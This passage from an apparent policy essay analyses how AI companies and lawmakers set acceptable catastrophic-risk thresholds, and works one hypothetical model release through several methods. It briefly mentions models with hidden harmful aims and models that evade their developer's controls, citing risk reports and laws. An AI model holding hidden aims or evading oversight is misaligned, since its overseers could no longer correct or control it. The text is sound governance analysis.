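Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also expresses likelihoods in words. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a model with hidden harmful aims in most situations, "very unlikely", and describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose such a model would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. If the two phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%. A limit of 0.1% would forbid the model on the first reading and allow it on the second.

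OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe harm, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as still the foundation of that approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, released that month, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds sufficient safeguards. Its staff consider the scale and probability of harm, the strength of the safeguards and the model's position on a set of capability tiers. When they could not rule out that a model had reached a higher tier, they treated it as if it had. Unlike Anthropic's test, OpenAI's doesn't consider benefits, but neither company puts a number on the acceptable level of risk.

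Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on capability levels. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. Like OpenAI, the company itself judges whether the argument is good enough.

### When rivals set the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world with existing models. A break-even calculation should use marginal risk, because p in that calculation is the risk that a decision adds. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, releasing another one adds little risk. But if every company reasons this way, the baseline rises, and small additions can accumulate into a large total risk.

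Suppose existing models create a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and every company promises not to release a model that would raise the risk at the time by more than a tenth. Without any company breaking its promise, the yearly risk could reach 0.31% after 12 releases and nearly 1% after 24. If the companies had instead promised to keep the yearly risk within a tenth of the original 0.1%, the limit would have stayed at 0.11% regardless of the number of releases.

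Some capability thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with known biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic measures how much a model helps with novel weapons relative to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

Companies can undercount the risk they add even when the baseline is clear. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. The first model released would add 1 percentage point of risk, and the second would add only 0.1, because an attacker needs just one. If each company expects the other to release anyway, each attributes only 0.1 points to its own release. Together the two releases add 1.1 points of risk, but the companies count only 0.2.

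Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company separated its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to those measures alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

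Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain cases involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In a close race with at least one careless rival, which may be the most likely case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

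OpenAI made a similar allowance earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind also warned in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

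Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Anthropic's policy offers some protection. If this marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish how it compared itself with competitors, and it promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Outsiders could then at least see total risk growing, but the policy does not limit how far it can grow.

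### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures but counts only deaths. Anthropic recommends that new laws use a definition in line with SB 53, but in its own policy "catastrophic" means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

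Treated as an exchange rate, California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion imply $20 million per death, about 40% more than the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 people and $1 billion, which implies $10 million. After negotiations with the governor, the state moved closer to California's text. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies roughly $100 million per death. That is five times the California figure, but presumably nobody at OpenAI thinks the value of a life differs between the framework and the law.

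The thresholds make little sense as prices. Under SB 53, an incident with 51 deaths and no damage would qualify, but one with exactly 50 deaths and exactly $1 billion of damage would not, although it would be a $2 billion loss at $20 million per death. A serious injury also counts as much as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation values one at about a tenth of a death. A disaster that kills five billion people falls into the same category as one that kills 51. Legislators chose the figures to separate large disasters from ordinary accidents, and a rough threshold can do that as long as the most important cases are far above it.

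SB 53's definition doesn't specify a likelihood. Britain's safety regulator also starts from 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so two companies could agree that a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to such an incident and disagree about whether the law covers it.

California also lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. A large developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds and how it assesses catastrophic risks. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a developer that commits to less is less exposed to fines. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

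The EU's approach comes closer to an acceptance rule. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the European market, public health, safety or society, not by a number of deaths. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, they set measurable tiers, mostly based on capabilities, add a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They may proceed only if it is. This gives a regulator a specific standard to challenge, but the company still writes it.

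Industry practice has shaped these laws. GovAI says company frameworks provided a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. New York's proposed ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not survive in its original form. None of the laws contains anything like the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% a month.

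### Who can stop a release

In most cases, only a developer's employees decide whether to release its model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it, unless marginal risk is central to the case. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. Their view of regulators seems right, because the people who would bear most of the risk have no vote at either company. Anthropic's policy similarly states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate.

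Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU market. The United States has no comparable licensing system for AI models, though a state can sue under existing law.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving governments the power to "block or deter" releases when a model is dangerous enough that a catastrophe is a serious possibility. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological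 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the company of monetising human life and dictating acceptable body counts. The charge about money misreads the trigger, for the reasons that apply to SB 53. The charge about body counts is stronger, because the death threshold in California determines which dangers a company must write about, whereas under the draft the same number would determine when the government may act at all. The government could not act against a model that posed an imminent risk of killing 40 people, or against one that slowly raised the yearly chance of a pandemic without making any particular attack imminent.

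Even above the trigger, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

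A judge who considered both would need a tradeoff weight. Suppose blocking a popular model would cost its users $2 billion. At $14.2 million per death, an attack that killed 60 people would be a loss of $852 million, so even if the attack were certain, the judge would leave the model on sale unless the attack also caused about $1.15 billion in other damage. If the attack could kill a million people, the judge would block the model at any probability above about 1 in 7,000. The draft sets neither a value for a death nor a standard of likelihood beyond "foreseeable" and "imminent", so different judges could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

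Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft bill. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk and would override state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. He thinks the draft has better provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a model than under existing law, because it would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

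Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that Anthropic would revise the bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough". In November Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

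## One release decision worked through with each method

Companies and legislators have avoided naming an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but nearly all the methods from earlier sections can produce one. Applying them to one invented case shows how much their answers differ.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model for one year. Compared with holding it back, releasing the model would bring American users $50 billion of benefit. It would also add a probability p that somebody uses the model to cause an epidemic that kills 1 million of the country's 340 million people, close to the American death toll from Covid-19. The aim is to find how large p can be before the company should hold the model back.

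### What AI is worth to its users

The $50 billion is hypothetical too, but economists have estimated something similar. Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so revenue is a poor guide to their value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

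The estimated consumer surplus from AI has risen quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson put it at $97 billion for 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the surveys, gives $116 billion for July 2025 and $183 billion for July 2026.

A minority of users accounts for most of these totals. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500, and the researchers capped each person's value at $500. They also left out companies' profits, effects on scientific discovery and harms such as addiction. Respondents never had to give anything up.

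The $183 billion covers all AI tools. One more model is worth much less, because people who already have a good chatbot gain little from another. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used American card payments to study paid subscriptions and found that consumers increasingly treat rival services as close substitutes. The surplus from all tools grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, partly because more people started using them. A single release worth $50 billion would equal about three-quarters of that growth, so the case is generous to the company, at least on consumer benefits.

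### The cost-benefit answer

At DOT's $14.2 million per expected death, the epidemic would be a $14.2 trillion loss. Dividing $50 billion by that loss gives a break-even probability of 0.35%, or 1 in 284.

The stakes look smaller for one person. The benefit averages $147 per American. A 0.35% chance of an event that kills 1 in 340 people gives each American a 1-in-97,000 chance of dying, and at a VSL of $14.2 million, the cost of that risk is also $147. The method is suitable for risks this small.

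If the event killed all 340 million Americans, each person's risk would equal p, and the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 97,000. This figure still doesn't count people in other countries or future generations.

Discounting raises the break-even probability when the harm comes long after the release. If thieves copy the model during its year on sale and cause the epidemic 20 years later, the break-even probability is 0.52% at a 2% discount rate and 1.4% at 7%. If the VSL also grows by 1.5% a year with incomes, the two figures are 0.39% and 1.0%.

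Both sides of this comparison are biased towards release. The surveys measure what users would demand to give up AI, which is typically more than they would pay for it, and the VSL is probably too low for a risk people haven't consented to. Doubling the VSL would lower the break-even probability to 0.18%.

### The British limits

To apply limits on individual risk, the company first calculates each American's added chance of death, which is p divided by 340. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which allows p to reach 3.4%. HSE usually requires no further action below 1 in a million a year, which corresponds to a p of 0.034%. If p is 0.5%, each person's risk is 1 in 68,000. That lies between the two levels, so the company would have to keep adding safeguards until the next one cost grossly more than it was worth.

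The criterion for large accidents, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths or more, is far stricter. One million deaths is 20,000 times 50, so extending the criterion in proportion, as HSE's withdrawn guidance did, gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

| Method | Highest acceptable p | Expected deaths at that p | Benefit lost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK individual risk, upper limit | 3.4% | 34,000 | $1.5 million |
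| Cost-benefit, deaths 20 years later, 7% rate | 1.4% | 13,600 | $3.7 million |
| Cost-benefit, deaths 20 years later, 2% rate | 0.52% | 5,200 | $9.6 million |
| Cost-benefit, deaths this year | 0.35% | 3,500 | $14.2 million |
| UK individual risk, lower limit | 0.034% | 340 | $147 million |
| UK large-accident criterion, extended | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | $5 trillion |

The last column divides $50 billion by the expected deaths. A regulator who refused a release just above the limit would be acting as if preventing a death were worth about that much.

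### Why the answers are so far apart

The highest limit in the table is more than 3 million times the lowest. The distinction in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* between safety rules based on equity, utility and technology partly explains the gap. An equity-based rule guarantees everyone a minimum level of protection whatever the benefits. A utility-based rule compares benefits with costs, and a technology-based rule requires the best available precautions in all circumstances.

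The individual limits are equity-based, so they do not depend on the $50 billion. Their weakness here is that they allow more deaths when the danger covers a larger population. If the same million deaths fell on a country of 34 million people, the upper limit would drop from 3.4% to 0.34%. This drop is meant to be fair to each individual, who would be ten times more likely to die, but someone who cares about the number of deaths would see no difference between the two countries.

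Cost-benefit analysis depends on the number of deaths and the size of the benefit, but not on how either is distributed, so it would give the same answer if all the benefits went to one state and all the deaths occurred in another.

The large-accident criterion doesn't depend on the benefit or the population. Its level comes from the decision on Canvey Island, so it describes how much risk people near one industrial area should have to tolerate. Even if one AI model were allowed as much risk as all of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites combined, its limit would be 1 in 71,000, about 250 times stricter than the cost-benefit answer.

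HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and the AI case shows why. The United States has had an epidemic this deadly within the past decade, so the background chance is probably closer to 1% a year than to 1 in 100 million. The extended criterion would forbid a release that raised that chance by more than about a millionth of its current level. Someone who thinks no company may gamble with a million lives could still accept that limit, but it is hard to defend as a consistent policy while governments tolerate much larger contributions to the same danger.

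A technology-based rule sets no limit on p. The company would have to install the best safeguards available, and could then release the model at whatever risk remained. HSE objects that such rules often ignore cost, and gives the example of requiring furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

### Scoring the release

The scoring method needs a weight instead of a price. Suppose a panel compares releasing the model with holding it back on two criteria, the benefit (from zero to $50 billion) and the added risk (from 0 to 1%). If p is 0.5%, the release scores 100 for benefit and 50 for safety, while holding back scores 0 and 100. Let w be the swing weight on the benefit, as a share of the total. The release wins if

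100w + 50(1 − w) > 100(1 − w)

which means w must be more than one third. At exactly one third, safety has twice the weight of the benefit, so the panel values avoiding the full 1% of risk at $100 billion. That 1% is 10,000 expected deaths, which makes $10 million per expected death. A panel that wanted its weights to match the $14.2 million figure would set w at 26% and hold the model back. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same verdict, since 0.5% is above the break-even probability of 0.35%.

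As with the fourth flood plan, widening a scale can change the result by accident. Suppose the panel sets w at 25% and rejects the release by 75 points to 62.5. Someone then extends the risk scale to 10% to also cover a version of the model without safeguards. The release now scores 95 for safety and wins by 96 points to 75, because the same weights imply $1.5 million per expected death instead of $15 million.

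### Estimates of p, and safer ways to release

The closest published estimate of p is in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Righetti considers AI that could teach an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and could also help them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

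At $14.2 million each, those deaths are a loss of $170 billion. A release that caused the whole increase and brought $50 billion of benefit would pass only if its safeguards removed at least 71% of the added deaths. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimates imply an increase of 6,000 deaths. With that estimate, safeguards would need to remove only 41% of the added deaths.

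The expert survey described earlier, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, supports the same conclusion. Its median estimates put the added yearly chance of a large epidemic at 1.2 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 points with them. If such epidemics were as deadly as the one in the hypothetical case, the release would pass only with the safeguards.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how much damage a model would add through cyberattacks and show how much that depends on who gets access. They multiply the expected number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it would do, subtract the damage that would happen without AI, and scale the result by how freely people can use the model. They compare the total with a $1 billion benchmark taken from state laws such as California's. For a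 model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they find that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under full public access to meet that benchmark.

That implies added damage of roughly $67 billion a year under public access. An analyst weighing this against $50 billion of benefits would also reject public access, but would approve the release if safeguards cut the damage by just over a quarter without reducing users' benefits. The $1 billion benchmark requires a cut of 98.5%, because it ignores the benefits. (In the epidemic case, the same benchmark would limit p to 1 in 14,200.) Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and don't intend the calculation to decide releases. The benchmark is also an imperfect fit, because the laws apply it to a single incident and the paper applies it to a year's total.

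The range of options can matter more than the limit. Suppose full release of the hypothetical model adds a 0.5% chance of the epidemic. The expected harm is $71 billion and the benefit is $50 billion, so the country has an expected net loss of $21 billion. The company could instead sell access only to customers it has checked. If that kept 40% of the benefit and a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be $20 billion and the expected harm $7.1 billion, for a net gain of $12.9 billion. An analyst who compared only full release with no release would have rejected the model and missed the best option.

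### Lives saved and deaths abroad

At $14.2 million per death, preventing about 3,500 deaths is worth as much as the $50 billion. If the model also helps doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, the break-even probability rises by 0.1 points, to 0.45%. If it helps them prevent 10,000 a year, about one American death in 300, the break-even probability is 1.35%. Even modest medical benefits can therefore be worth more than all the value consumers report, provided the benefits are real and come from this release.

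But epidemics cross borders. If the disease killed the same share of people everywhere, about 24 million would die. Valuing each death at $14.2 million while counting only the American benefit lowers the break-even probability to 0.015%, or 1 in 6,800.

That comparison understates the benefits of release, because people outside the United States would use the model too. If people everywhere gained in proportion to their incomes, the worldwide benefit would be about $200 billion and the break-even probability would be 0.059%. If the analyst also scaled the value of each death to local income, the break-even probability would return to 0.35%, because benefits and losses would both be proportional to income. So the effect of counting the whole world depends mainly on whether the analyst values a foreign death as much as an American one.

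### A rival with an equal model

The company may argue that its release adds little risk because a competitor is about to release an equally capable model. Suppose the rival's release would cut the risk that this model adds from 0.5% to 0.05%. It would also remove much of the benefit, because the two services are close substitutes. If the benefit falls from $50 billion to $5 billion, the break-even probability also falls tenfold, to 0.035%, and the release still fails because the added risk is higher than that.

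The decision changes only if the rival's model reduces the risk added by the second release by a larger share than it reduces the added benefit. This could happen because an attacker needs only one model, while customers still gain lower prices and more choice from a second. If the second release is still worth $10 billion, its break-even probability is 0.07%, and it passes with a net gain of $2.9 billion.

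If both companies count their own model as the second one, each calculates a gain of $2.9 billion. Together, the two models bring $60 billion in benefits and a 0.55% chance of the epidemic, for an expected harm of $78 billion. The country's net expected loss is $18 billion, even though both companies' arithmetic is correct. Avoiding that loss would require a rule that covers both companies or an agreement between them.

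### An error in p, and many releases

A tenfold error could reverse the decision if the estimate of p is between 0.035% and 3.5%. Errors that large are quite possible, since Righetti's range for the risk that AI could add runs from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. People disagree even more on broader questions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers put existential risk from AI between 0% and 70%, while the middle 90% of AI models that answered the same question put it between 3.5% and 15.8%. A company that asked AI models to estimate p might therefore get a much narrower range, but models trained on similar text can agree and still be wrong.

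Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe can also change the decision, even when nobody has made an error. Suppose analysts consider probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. The middle estimate is well below the break-even probability of 0.35%, but the average is 0.37%, slightly above it. Expected value depends on the average, so the release narrowly fails, though a company using only the middle estimate would have approved it.

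If companies released 20 models in a year and each added a 0.35% chance of a separate epidemic, the chance of at least one would be 6.8%. The benefits would still outweigh that risk if each model added its own $50 billion, but the total would then be $1 trillion, more than five times what Americans say all AI tools are worth to them. If the 20 models together added $50 billion, each could add only a 0.018% chance of an epidemic before the risk outweighed the benefits.

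A yearly limit for the whole industry avoids having to guess how much of the benefit belongs to each model. Dividing the entire $183 billion by $14.2 trillion gives 1.3% a year, the highest chance of the epidemic that all consumer uses of AI together could justify on this basis. A regulator would still have to divide the limit among companies, and should set it well below 1.3%, since a release that uses up the limit without adding much benefit leaves everyone worse off.

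### Which changes matter most

| Change to the case | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35% |
| VSL of $6.6 million or $21.5 million (HHS's low and high values) | 0.76% or 0.23% |
| Deaths come 20 years later, at 2% or 7% | 0.52% or 1.4% |
| Model also prevents 10,000 deaths | 1.35% |
| Same death rate worldwide, benefits abroad included | 0.059% |
| Twenty releases share the $50 billion | 0.018% each |
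| Same death rate worldwide, American benefits only | 0.015% |
| Everyone in the United States dies | 0.001% |

The break-even probability depends most on the size of the disaster, then on whose deaths count and how many releases share the benefit. Going from the low to the high VSL changes it by a factor of about three, even though most of the argument about cost-benefit analysis is over the VSL. If the event killed everyone in the world and only American benefits counted, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 2.3 million.

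The methods don't produce a single limit, but they mostly agree on extreme cases. A release that added a 5% chance of killing a million Americans would exceed even the loosest limit calculated here, the 3.4% from the British individual-risk rule. To pass the cost-benefit test, it would need $710 billion of benefits, nearly four times what American consumers now get from all AI, or it would have to prevent about 46,500 deaths a year in addition to the $50 billion of benefits. A release that added a 1-in-a-million chance of the same event would pass every test except the extended criterion for industrial accidents.

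The expert estimates for biological risk, from 0.1 points with safeguards to 1.2 points without them, fall between those extremes. In that range, the decision depends on whether the model saves lives, how many foreigners are counted and how many similar models come out that year. Tighter access can still settle some of these cases. Limiting access to checked customers cut p tenfold in the example, a larger change than the gap between HHS's low and high VSL.
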